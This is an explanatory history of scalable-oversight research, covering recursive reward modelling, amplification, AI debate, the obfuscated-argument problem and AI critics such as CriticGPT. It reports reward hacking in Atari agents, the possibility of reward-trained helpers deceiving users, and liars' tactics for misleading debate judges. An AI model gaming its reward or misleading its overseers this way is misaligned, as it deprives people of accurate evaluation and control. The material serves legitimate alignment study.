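One reader of Vika's announcement did not see where the "for all" came from, since splitting 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 into two smaller sums only produces more sums. Leike answered that recursive reward modelling splits up only the evaluation. One agent proposes a plan x, and the helper names the plan's largest weakness y. The user decides whether y is a weakness and how serious it is, then passes or fails the plan. The "for all" comes from the requirement that a good plan survive every objection the helper could raise.

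Suppose the plan is to move a hospital's patient records to a new computer system over a weekend. The helper objects that doctors won't be able to look up allergies on Saturday. If the user can't tell how serious the objection is, another agent can help her evaluate it, perhaps by pointing out that every ward keeps printed copies. The formula is now ∃x ∀y ∃z φ(x, y, z), and each further level adds another quantifier. Leike and colleagues observe that mathematicians can write basically every formal statement they care about with a finite number of alternations between ∃ and ∀, which suggests to them that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks.

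However, writing a statement in this form is much easier than determining whether it is true. The "for all" is justified only if the helper finds a fatal weakness whenever one exists. Paul Christiano, replying to the same reader, called the analogy loose because real training doesn't find the best possible action at each step.

### Proof by induction

Proof by induction establishes a claim about every whole number by proving it for the first number and then proving that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. Leike and colleagues suggest a similar argument for their series of agents. The user trains A₁ directly, so A₁ does what she intends. With A₁'s help she can evaluate A₂ properly, so A₂ also does what she intends, and so on.

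An ordinary induction can continue forever because nothing is lost at any step. But an agent trained on imperfect feedback only approximately does what the user intends, and its mistakes may cause bigger ones in the next agent. Leike and colleagues call this an important open question. Their argument works only if there is a limit to how far errors can accumulate.

A simple illustration shows how much depends on this. Suppose the user can recognise 95% of the kinds of fault that matter in the first agent's work, and at each later level she loses another 5% of the kinds she could recognise at the level below. After k levels she recognises 0.95ᵏ of them. Suppose instead that some form of checking restores half of everything lost so far before each new loss.

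| Level | Kinds of fault missed, without correction | Kinds of fault missed, with half of earlier losses restored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 9.3% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 9.5% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 9.5% |

The evaluation eventually becomes worthless without correction, even though each step looks quite reliable. Correction makes the losses level off below 10%, however long the series gets.

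Leike and colleagues hope to get this second kind of behaviour by using groups of agents or by training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. Such checks help only if the agents tend to miss different mistakes. If all the agents are copies of one model, as the proposal allows, they may well miss the same ones. The table is also optimistic because it leaves out judge hacking, which can make even a 5% gap account for most of the faults in the finished work.

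In one of Christiano and colleagues' small amplification experiments, a model had to work out where an item would end up after up to 63 repetitions of the same shuffle. To answer for 40 repetitions, a program asked the model two questions about 20 repetitions each. At each extra level of splitting, the combined system was slightly less accurate than the model had been one level down, because it needed several correct answers at once. The model still learned the task. But the program split every question correctly and could return a question mark when the answers it received were inconsistent, advantages that a person evaluating novels doesn't have.

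### Leaving nothing out

The user also has to decide what her helpers should evaluate. Leike and colleagues say that together they must cover every aspect of the work. If nobody evaluates some aspect, training can push it in any direction. None of the four helpers in the novel example looks for plagiarism, so an agent might earn excellent reports on plot, grammar, characters and prose by copying chapters from published books.

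The simplest form of iterated amplification is less vulnerable to missed considerations. Christiano and colleagues imagine comparing two designs for a city's public transport by asking about usefulness, cost and risks, and splitting these further, down to the interest rate on the city's debt. The subquestions don't have to be complete or efficient, as long as they improve the answer. If the person forgets to ask about noise, the model learns to give answers that ignore noise. By contrast, an agent trained to design a transport system for high reward gains by accepting more noise to save money. Christiano and colleagues expect many important uses of amplification to involve a learned reward too, and these would have the same weakness.

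Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to split the evaluation and another, the critic, name aspects the proposal leaves out. This makes the user's job easier, because she is more likely to see that plagiarism matters when the critic mentions it than to think of it herself. But she learns little when the critic finds nothing, unless she already has reason to think it is good at finding omissions. Their other suggestion is to judge a split by what happens later in the real world, which might take months for a novel.

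### Five challenges and a frozen reward model

Recursion adds these problems to the ones that reward modelling already has. Leike and colleagues list five:

- **Amount of feedback.** The reward model has to become accurate with as many labels as developers can afford. As a guide to costs, they estimate that annotating all 500,000 hours of feature films in the Internet Movie Database would cost about $50 million.
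- **Feedback distribution.** An agent may reach situations very different from the reward model's training examples.
- **Reward hacking.** Besides exploiting errors in the reward model, an agent may interfere with the machinery that computes the reward. For example, Super Mario World lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score.
- **Unacceptable outcomes.** A cooking robot has to learn not to use poisonous ingredients without ever trying them.
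- **The reward-result gap.** Even with a correct reward model, an agent may learn the wrong behaviour, for instance because it explored too little.

They think the greatest weakness of reward modelling may be that agents exploit errors in the reward model. Their evidence comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), in which Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine video games without showing them the score. The agents started by imitating an expert player. An annotator then compared pairs of clips about 1.7 seconds long, and a reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons while the agent was training.

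The researchers then took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, even though the reward model was finished from the start. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where they found loopholes in the reward model and their predicted reward rose dramatically while their true score collapsed.

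Hero is the most worrying of the three because Leike and colleagues list it among the games where the learned reward matched the true score well. A reward model can therefore pass a test on ordinary play and still fail when a new agent trains against it.

When the annotator kept comparing new clips during training, agents sometimes exploited the reward model temporarily, but Ibarz and colleagues found no persistent hacking. Once an exploit became common, it appeared in the clips, the annotator marked it down, and the reward model changed. This is good evidence that continuing feedback helps when the annotator can recognise an exploit. In most of the experiments, though, the annotator was a program that knew the true score. Human annotators did clearly worse than this program in three games. In Montezuma's Revenge, this was partly because they penalised the character's death, which the game's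 score does not. A user who relies on helpers may also fail to recognise an exploit.

### Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling compared

In the discussion under Vika's announcement, Dai asked whether the proposal was new, since Christiano had already written about applying reward modelling recursively. Leike said his group had thought of amplification as something quite different while developing its ideas. Christiano defined iterated amplification broadly, as one procedure that makes an agent more capable, usually by letting someone call on several copies of it, and another that trains a new agent from the result. Recursive reward modelling fits this definition, with reward modelling as the training step. Christiano believed the DeepMind group had arrived at the idea mostly independently.

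The narrower version of amplification trains a model to imitate a person's reasoning. Leike and colleagues give the example of estimating how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert might ask for the country's population, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year, and how long pineapples stay in storage, and the model learns to reason in the same way. In recursive reward modelling, by contrast, the agent can reach its estimate by any method, and the user breaks down only the task of checking it. Leike and colleagues think imitating the expert would produce models that are easier to understand and trust, but possibly less competitive.

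| | Debate | Iterated amplification by imitation | Recursive reward modelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models in training | Two debaters, usually copies of one model | One answering model, and a second that imitates how the person splits questions and combines answers | A series of agents, possibly copies of one model, with reward models |
| Training signal | Winning or losing the whole debate | The answer that the person reaches with the help of several copies | The score from a reward model that learned from assisted feedback |
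| What the human does | Judges debates | Writes subquestions and combines the answers | Evaluates outcomes with help, and decides how to split the evaluation |
| Main assumption | It is harder to lie than to refute a lie | A person with several copies does better than one copy alone | Intentions are learnable, evaluating is easier than producing, and errors don't build up |

Irving and colleagues argue that debate and amplification are approximately equivalent because they match two definitions of PSPACE. Debate matches the definition based on games of polynomial length between two opponents, and amplification matches the one based on recursion of polynomial depth. For example, two debaters can settle who wins a turn-limited game of Go by playing it. An amplified model can check whether each possible first move leaves the opponent in a losing position. Each check is the same kind of problem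 for a game one move shorter, so the depth of the recursion equals the length of the game.

Amplification's answering model also corresponds to a debater, and the step that combines the subanswers corresponds to the judge. Unlike the second debater, the model that writes subquestions learns by imitating people, not by trying to expose the answering model's mistakes. This difference matters when there are many possible questions. Suppose a person can compare two holiday destinations at a time and there are 1,024 to choose from. In a debate, Alice names the best one and Bob fails to name a better one, whereas amplification needs a knockout tournament with ten rounds. Irving and colleagues note that the difference disappears if the model that writes subquestions trains as an opponent of the answering model.

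*Weak HCH accesses EXP* argues that recursive reward modelling and amplification can both reach EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. It lists debate in its original form under PSPACE, which is contained in EXP. HCH is the ideal that amplification by imitation approaches, a tree of people who consult other people. The result assumes that training is optimal. Recursion of polynomial depth gives only PSPACE, so any additional power has to come from deeper recursion, where even tiny errors would have many more levels in which to grow.

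It is harder to predict what the agents would be like after such training. As *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* explains, the ideal for amplification by imitation contains only people. In recursive reward modelling, people alternate with models that have learned to maximise a reward. Those models could be useful because they might have ideas that no person would, but some might also have learned to deceive the people they advise. Debate carries a similar risk, because skilled debaters might manipulate the judge.

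Christiano wrote on LessWrong that debate isn't strictly a form of iterated amplification. But he and Irving believed the two methods were similar enough that they would probably either both work or both fail.

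## Debates between people and the obfuscated argument problem, 2019–2020

In 2019, language models could not yet hold a debate in words. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed that researchers start without them, with people playing both the debaters and the judge. Such experiments involve no machine learning, but they require skill in running studies on people. Most AI safety researchers lacked that skill, so Irving and Askell asked social scientists to help.

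Irving and Askell wanted to know whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given judge and kind of question. Counting how often honest debaters win isn't enough to answer this, because most people have little practice at sustained lying and a trained model might be much better at it. They also suspected that debate amplifies a judge's existing tendencies. A judge who drops a bias when someone points it out would do better with debate, while a judge who enjoys hearing her prejudices confirmed would do worse. Nobody knew which kind of judge most people would be.

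Suitable questions are hard to find. The experimenters must know the answer and the judge must not, and the false answer has to be plausible. The judge needs some facts she can check. The full argument must be too long to fit in the debate, because otherwise the honest debater could write it out. Only the arguments should reveal which debater is lying, not other clues such as a long pause to think up a lie.

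People at OpenAI had already tried a few debates about theoretical computer science. One was about whether random choices allow computers to solve more problems in polynomial time. The judge misunderstood the question, the honest debater didn't notice, and the judge picked the liar. (Irving and Askell place the misunderstanding in this debate, but Irving's spoken account to the Future of Life Institute places it in a later one about quantum computers.) In the debate about quantum computers, the judge asked questions throughout, and each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia. The liar invented an algorithm. The honest debater quoted a sentence saying that the probabilities of all outcomes must add up to 1, and showed that a step of the algorithm broke this rule. Everyone who judged the debate identified the honest debater.

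### A model of when the truth wins

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied the same question mathematically. In their simplest model, the world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The question is the value of f, also between 0 and 1, which depends on some of these features. The debaters answer a₁ and a₂, then take turns revealing one feature each per round for N rounds. They cannot lie about a feature, but they choose which ones to reveal. The judge knows how likely every possible world is and uses this and the revealed features to update her estimate of f. If her final estimate is e, the first debater scores |e − a₂| − |e − a₁| and the second scores the negative of that, so each wants the final estimate to be closer to its own answer.

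If f depends on at most N features, the true answer wins, because either debater alone can reveal all of them. With one more relevant feature, the answer can be as wrong as the scale allows in the worst case, and wrong by 1/2 on average.

Suppose a bridge is safe only if all 11 of its cables are sound, and each cable is equally likely to be sound or not. In a ten-round debate about a safe bridge, the honest debater can show the judge ten sound cables while the liar talks about something irrelevant, and the judge will still think the bridge has only a 50% chance of being safe. On other questions, the answer can change until the last fact is known. If the question is whether an odd number of switches are on, each new switch that turns out to be on reverses the answer. A judge who expects nearly all switches to be off will be confident after every turn, even though she keeps changing her mind.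 A liar can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that happens to have an equally unlikely solution, which the honest debater then has to use one or more turns to explain.

Kovařík and Carey suggest that if swapping the order of the debaters changes their scores a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. The experiments with handwritten digits fit this pattern. When the liar had to commit to a digit, the advantage of moving second shrank and the judge became much more accurate.

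The order of the evidence does not matter when the pieces are independent, as they roughly are when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. The length of the debate still does. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, ten facts each double the odds of the true answer, and one fact multiplies the odds of the false answer by eight. Together, the facts favour the true answer by 128 to 1. In a one-round debate, each side uses its best fact, and the judge favours the false answer by 4 to 1. After three rounds she is undecided, and she favours the true answer only after the fourth. Wei Dai had raised a similar worry about answers that rest on many weak pieces of evidence.

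The model leaves out claims such as "this brown patch is the dog's ear", which cover many features at once and commit the debater to all of them. Kovařík and Carey think such claims are critical to debate's success, and testing them required debates in ordinary language.

### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving ran such debates at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. *Writeup* compares the problem to paying a physicist according to how good her answers look to a layperson, which would encourage lazy and incorrect answers. The researchers reasoned that if no set of rules could get good answers from human experts, it would probably also be hard to get them from a model that knew more than any human.

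The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader must say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. The debaters understood the physics well and the judges did not. One debater defended the correct answer honestly, while the other defended a worse answer by any means. The target was for judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

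The first judges were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, who tended to rush. The researchers then tried very smart and motivated judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably, so the researchers concentrated on the rules. They mostly tested new rules on themselves, looked for ways to cheat, and revised the rules.

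### New rules for old tricks

The first problem was that dishonest debaters evaded questions. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant, then posed a new question instead of answering. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. Dishonest debaters also gained an advantage by speaking first and breaking the problem down in a misleading way, and every claim they made after that could be true.

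The researchers replaced free discussion with structured rounds. In each round, both debaters simultaneously support their positions with two to four short claims, then object to parts of each other's arguments. A debater may concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round. Whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate, so the judge has to decide only the narrow point disputed in that round.

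This let debaters mislead by implication. For example, a liar might say that melting ice adds water to the tub and that adding water to a tub raises the level. Both statements sound right, but the level stays the same because the ice was already displacing that much water. If all the liar's claims are true, the honest debater has no false claim to select for the next round. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe the solution, a meta-debate. Every round includes the extra question of which answer is better given everything the debaters have said in that round. The honest debater can select this question and explain why the claims don't support the conclusion.

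The researchers also had judges choose the better answer instead of deciding whether a claim was true. France has no king, so it isn't obvious whether "the king of France is bald" is true or false, but it is easy to give a better answer than yes or no.

Debates could also loop. If a randomly chosen debater picks the next topic, a liar can return to the same question whenever its turn comes, and the debate may never reach a point the judge can settle. Barnes and Christiano made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the topic. If neither is willing, the debate ends, and if both are, one is chosen at random. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times and regain them by exposing it, while a liar facing a sound argument keeps losing points because there is no mistake to expose.

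Debates about probabilities needed a different scoring rule. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so, while the liar says 99.99%. The liar's number looks better whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98% of the time, so a debater trained to win as often as possible would learn to exaggerate. Barnes and Christiano used a scoring rule based on the logarithm of the probability that each debater gave to what happened. When the claim is true, the liar gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02, relative to the honest debater. When it is false, the liar loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3. The liar's average result is 0.98 × 0.02 − 0.02 × 5.3, a loss of about 0.09 per claim.

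Debaters must also say how their probabilities depend on each other. An honest debater may know that two of the liar's claims cannot both be true without knowing which is false. Giving each claim 50% separately would suggest a 25% chance that both are true. Under the new rules, the honest debater can give the first claim a 50% probability and say that the second has a 0% probability if the first is true.

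### Cross-examining a saved copy

The most original change dealt with ambiguity. Suppose the liar claims that there are five primes up to 10, with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". There are really four (2, 3, 5 and 7), and the liar gets five by counting 5 twice. The liar can say that "between" includes 5 if the honest debater disputes the second count, and that it excludes 5 if the honest debater objects that the two ranges overlap.

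In the physics debates, one dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air inside it. The remaining ice does sink lower, but the total water displaced does not increase. Debaters had only 250 characters to explain this to someone who didn't know the physics. The judge couldn't punish every ambiguous statement, because honest debaters made them too.

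When the debaters are models, a copy of a debater can be saved each time it makes a statement, and its opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy was saved before the opponent's attack, so it can't tailor its answer to the part of the argument under attack. If the copy consistently answers that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the part of the argument that needs the other meaning. If the copy's answers vary, the honest debater can ask several times and show the judge the contradiction.

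The researchers could not save a copy of a human debater to question later, so they used substitutes. In one version, if a debater gave an unexpected answer under cross-examination, the opponent could go back to the original statement and replay the debate from there. In another, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement answered instead.

Cross-examination also extends what debate can do in theory. In the original game, a program can find the winner under perfect play by trying every possible transcript, using only enough memory to hold one at a time, so the game cannot settle questions outside PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues proved that debate with cross-examination can settle questions in NEXP, short for non-deterministic exponential time. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, even if the solution itself is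 exponentially long. It is the exponential-time counterpart of NP and contains all of PSPACE.

Alice and Bob check a long computation by repeatedly halving it. If the memory holds 100 bits, Alice can state its contents at each midpoint, but if it holds 2¹⁰⁰ bits, she can only describe them vaguely. After two rounds, she can reinterpret the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch, and Bob cannot pin down the error with any practical number of questions.

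Suppose Bob can question copies of Alice saved at the start of the debate. He might ask for the 5,000th bit of memory after a million steps. The copies don't know which steps will be disputed, so if they answer consistently, their answers form a single fixed record of the entire computation, even though nobody writes it down. Bob runs on the same network as Alice and is assumed to know how the copies will answer. He can therefore find a faulty step in the record, which involves few enough bits for the judge to check. If Alice changes one of those bits, Bob can ask a saved copy about it and expose the contradiction.

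This proof, like the original one, assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. It also doesn't show that training would work. A liar benefits if its own copies agree with one another while its opponent can't predict what they will say, but the opponent is another copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates must make the same move without secretly coordinating. They think the game has no equilibrium, so training might be unstable.

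### Arguments nobody can refute

Barnes once played both sides of a debate about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. The dishonest case used Bernoulli's principle, which says that faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure. Barnes was fairly sure the conclusion was wrong, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she couldn't find a faulty step in the argument.

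In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* invited skilled arguers to play the liar against trained honest debaters. The judges had five minutes for the final round. To qualify as judges, online workers had to answer all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

By December, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that liars could often defeat the new rules with what they called obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for false conclusions in which neither debater can find the faulty step, though both may know that the conclusion is false. The liar doesn't have to understand the argument any better than the honest debater.

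To build an obfuscated argument, the liar picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The liar then asserts that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. At least one of these assertions is false, but neither debater knows which. The liar defends each of them in the same way, with further subclaims, until the argument is very large.

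Formal logic gives a clean version. Let F be false, and let A be a statement with a 50% chance of being true. The liar claims:

1. A is true.
2. A implies F.

If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because logicians count any implication from a false statement as true. To defend A, the liar picks an unrelated statement B, also with a 50% chance of being true, and makes two new claims, that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. The liar defends the second claim in the same way with a new statement, C. There are now four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten levels, only one of the 1,024 claims is false.

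Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them faulty, and the judge has time to check ten at random. The chance of finding the fault is 10/1,000, or 1%. If the judge initially thought the argument equally likely to be sound or to have one such fault, finding no fault in ten steps should raise her confidence that it is sound from 50% to only about 50.3%. She would have to check 500 steps for an even chance of finding the fault.

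Debate was supposed to avoid this search. In the debate about counting primes, Bob knew the true counts, so he could pick the false half every time. If he had to guess each time, he would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking correctly ten times in a row. Random checks work much better when a false conclusion requires many errors. If 100 of the 1,000 steps had to be faulty, ten random checks would find at least one faulty step about 65% of the time.

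### Why the judge can't tell

A correct argument may also have 1,000 steps, and an error in any of them could ruin it. A dishonest debater can say that such an argument probably contains a mistake that is too hard to find, which is exactly what an honest debater says about an obfuscated argument. Checking a few steps rarely helps the judge tell the two arguments apart, because the steps checked will always pass if the argument is correct and almost always pass if it is obfuscated.

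Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody knew those primes in 2020, but quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says yes, reports the result of such a test, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The liar picks a number X and claims that there are no such factors below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't always tell which one to attack, since that would let it find the factors. The liar also says that the proof about the test contains a mistake, but that it can't say where.

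Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater could probably convince the judge that finding a mistake in the proof would be much easier than factoring the number. The liar's failure to find a mistake would then count in favour of the proof, while the honest debater's failure to find a factor would mean little. They believe the physics arguments are harder to tell apart.

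An argument that doesn't follow the reasoning that led the debater to its answer is not necessarily dishonest. Honest experts may also argue this way when they talk to laypeople, because they have to spell out intuitions and shortcuts that they normally take for granted. One honest argument about physics had around 30 questions even though it was only partly expanded. On the questions at the ends of its branches, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points. To favour the honest debater on those questions, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

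One reader suggested that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. That would help if the honest debater could explain its suspicion. But an expert who has solved many physics problems might have only a feeling that this approach makes things messy and another would be cleaner, and a layperson has no way to check that feeling.

The evidence that people can build such arguments reliably is limited. Barnes and Christiano report that they seemed able to build one for every physics question they were studying, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes told Filan (2021) in a podcast interview that the team had not established the result in a way that should necessarily convince other people, but she was pessimistic anyway. Irving and others had known for years that debaters might be unable to compute the best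 reply. The new observation was that a liar could apparently create this situation on purpose in an ordinary argument.

### Limited computing power

The theorems about PSPACE and NEXP avoid the problem by assuming that the honest debater can find any flaw, however long the search. Nobody expected real models to have unlimited computing power, but researchers hoped they would learn clever ways of representing a problem and could spell out only the parts the judge needed to see. Barnes and Christiano came to think this was too optimistic, because a model may be able to identify a false conclusion without being able to find the wrong step in someone else's argument.

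If debaters are limited to polynomial-time computation, then by Barnes and Christiano's analogy, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA (Merlin-Arthur). In this class, Merlin provides a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time, using random choices and accepting a small chance of error. MA is therefore much like NP. Debate would then add little, because the debaters could write out their whole arguments and a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through every step. This approach might still handle arguments too long for any person to read, but not the exponentially large ones for which the researchers had designed cross-examination.

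Much expert knowledge comes from experience and has no short proof. A physicist may have learned that arguments about energy usually work better than arguments about forces. To defend this in a debate, she would have to split her past problems in half, say how often each approach had worked in each half, and then split the halves again. She won't remember those results, and an efficient model won't have stored them either.

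Barnes and Christiano hoped to handle such knowledge with a method called learning the prior, later renamed imitative generalisation. People would check a general rule once, instead of arguing about it whenever it came up. In Barnes's example, a model writes instructions for recognising dog breeds. People use the instructions to label photographs of dogs whose breeds are known, and also judge how plausible the instructions are. "A husky is a photograph with snow in it" might fit the known examples, but people would find it implausible. Barnes told Filan that nobody yet had a practical version. The main difficulty was writing down everything a large network has learned in a form that people can understand and a computer can easily improve.

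### The same problem in amplification

Iterated amplification has no dishonest debater, but it can run into the same difficulty, because some ways of splitting a question include subquestions that the model can't answer reliably. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 subanswers, a single mistake can make it wrong. The person can't always tell a bad split from a good one without going through the whole tree of subquestions, because both may look equally convincing.

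The same problem can arise in recursive reward modelling when a user splits an evaluation among helpers. Each helper may truthfully report that its part of a plan looks fine, with a small chance of error, while one fatal flaw remains in a part that no helper understands well enough. Adding helpers won't solve this unless one of them can find the flaw. Any method that breaks a large judgement into small ones needs either a way to locate the faulty piece or a reason to believe that a wrong conclusion would require many faulty pieces. Since 2023, researchers have designed new debate protocols to meet this need.

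## AI critics and assisted evaluation on books, code and proofs, 2021–2026

Recursive reward modelling depends on people being able to split a large judgement into smaller ones. The research organisation Ought tested this idea, which it called factored cognition, with people instead of models. In *Evaluating arguments one step at a time* (2020), participants checked claims about film reviews by judging single steps of an argument. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes the results of this and similar trials as generally mixed. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) still treated it as an open question how many natural tasks people can split up, and studied book summarisation, a task that a program could split.

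### Summarising novels from the bottom up

An OpenAI labeller took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it. In that time, the labeller could have done more than 50 short summarising tasks. In Wu and colleagues' system, a program cut each book into about 200 passages, and a version of the language model GPT-3 summarised each one. The program then joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. Two more rounds usually produced a single summary of the book, at most 384 tokens long. The model also received its summaries of earlier parts as context for the story.

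All the training feedback concerned these small tasks. A labeller read the same text as the model, either a passage of the book at the bottom level or a series of the model's own summaries at higher levels. She then wrote a summary or chose the better of two by the model. The reward model and reinforcement learning worked much as they had for Reddit posts. The researchers started training on passages from the opening of each book and moved up a level once the summaries below looked reasonable. By reading the lower-level summaries, a labeller could compare summaries of several chapters without reading the chapters.

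For the final test, two labellers read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and just over 15% got a 5. Labellers sometimes gave human-written summaries these scores too, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human-written ones.

Many of the model's book summaries read like lists of events. Its best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* starts with his election in 2008 and leaves out the childhood, marriage and early career that the best human-written summary covers. Other omissions and errors arose because the model read each book in pieces. A clue in a mystery may look trivial until the last chapter, and a love affair can develop through details that are each too small for a chapter summary. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the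 main character for her hand in a dance, but the model mistook this for a marriage proposal because it could not see the rest of the chapter.

Such a mistake is hard to correct at higher levels. Labellers judged each summary only against the text directly below it, so a labeller who read about a proposal in the lower summaries had no reason to doubt it. The model also received no reward for including a detail that turned out to be useful at a higher level. Whole books received lower ratings than any of the separate tasks because errors from every level accumulated in the final summary. Leike and colleagues had worried about this accumulation in 2018.

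More training at the higher levels did not help. A model trained only on the first group of passages in each book, and on the summary that combined them, did about as well as one trained on all levels. The last large model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues never found out why and could not rule out a bug. One possible reason is that labellers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent. They would have preferred labellers to judge each summary against the book, using the lower summaries as an aid and checking the original when something seemed contradictory. But GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, and this method would have made labelling harder.

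### A critic for summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI next trained models to imitate human examples of summarising one aspect of a passage and of criticising such summaries. One passage is about a quiet king who gives no orders and does everything himself. A summary describes the setting as a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the story takes place in a video game, since the king is Steve from Minecraft.

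To find out whether critiques help, the researchers had labellers list every flaw they could find in a summary. Half of the labellers also saw eight critiques by the model, which they could use, edit or ignore. Those labellers found about 50% more flaws than the others and took only slightly longer. For summaries written by the model, the critiques raised the share of summaries in which labellers found any flaw from 54% to 78% and lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

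Labellers who make more criticisms may be accepting bad objections rather than judging better, so the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. The people who had planted the flaws considered 73% of the unassisted critiques valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so the additional critiques were about as good as the rest.

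This is fairly good evidence that a critic can improve a person's judgement, although the labellers still missed most of the planted flaws. It is weaker evidence that critics help with tasks beyond a person's ability, because a labeller could do the whole job alone in about ten minutes and the critiques mainly made up for a lack of thoroughness.

A critic can also help only with flaws that it puts into words. To estimate how much it leaves out, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question and compared two ways of choosing between them:

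- **By score.** The model estimates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the researchers keep the answer with the lower estimate.
- **By critique.** The model criticises both answers, a person judges how serious the criticisms are, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious one.

Choosing summaries by the model's scores gave better results than choosing by its critiques, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. If the model could explain every flaw it detects, critiques should work at least as well as scores. Scores also did better on logic puzzles, while critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension.

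Some of the gap may be harmless. The model may have learned that a certain style of writing tends to go with flawed answers, and mark an answer down without detecting any particular flaw. But the gap may also include real flaws that the person never hears about. A debater has the same problem if it can tell that a conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step in the argument.

### CriticGPT and invented bugs

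McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to computer code that ChatGPT had written for real users' requests. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that quoted parts of a program and commented on what was wrong with them. They trained it in four steps:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
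2. The contractors ranked several critiques of the altered program, including their own description.
3. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and the critic trained against it.
4. For each new program, a search procedure generated 28 critiques and picked the one with the highest reward, plus a bonus for every passage it commented on.

Contractors could check critiques against the inserted bugs. Without a known bug, they agreed less about which critique was better, and critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse. Getting good feedback on the critic was therefore hard even with only one level of assistance.

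Reviewers from the same pool of contractors wrote critiques for comparison. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Contractors preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on bugs ChatGPT had made. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers, who made fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software library a program used.

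CriticGPT reported bugs that did not exist, and complained about trivial things, much more often than people did. A longer critique is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. The researchers could adjust this balance by changing the bonus for length, but they did not know which balance would produce the best training data. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments wrote more complete critiques than unaided contractors did, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT produced alone.

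McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which contained no code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In the other three quarters or so, the reported problem was wrong or at least exaggerated. When second contractors reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they lowered the rating as much for only 6% of them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the critic had selected the answers in the first group, but the critic did find hundreds of errors that OpenAI's normal process had missed.

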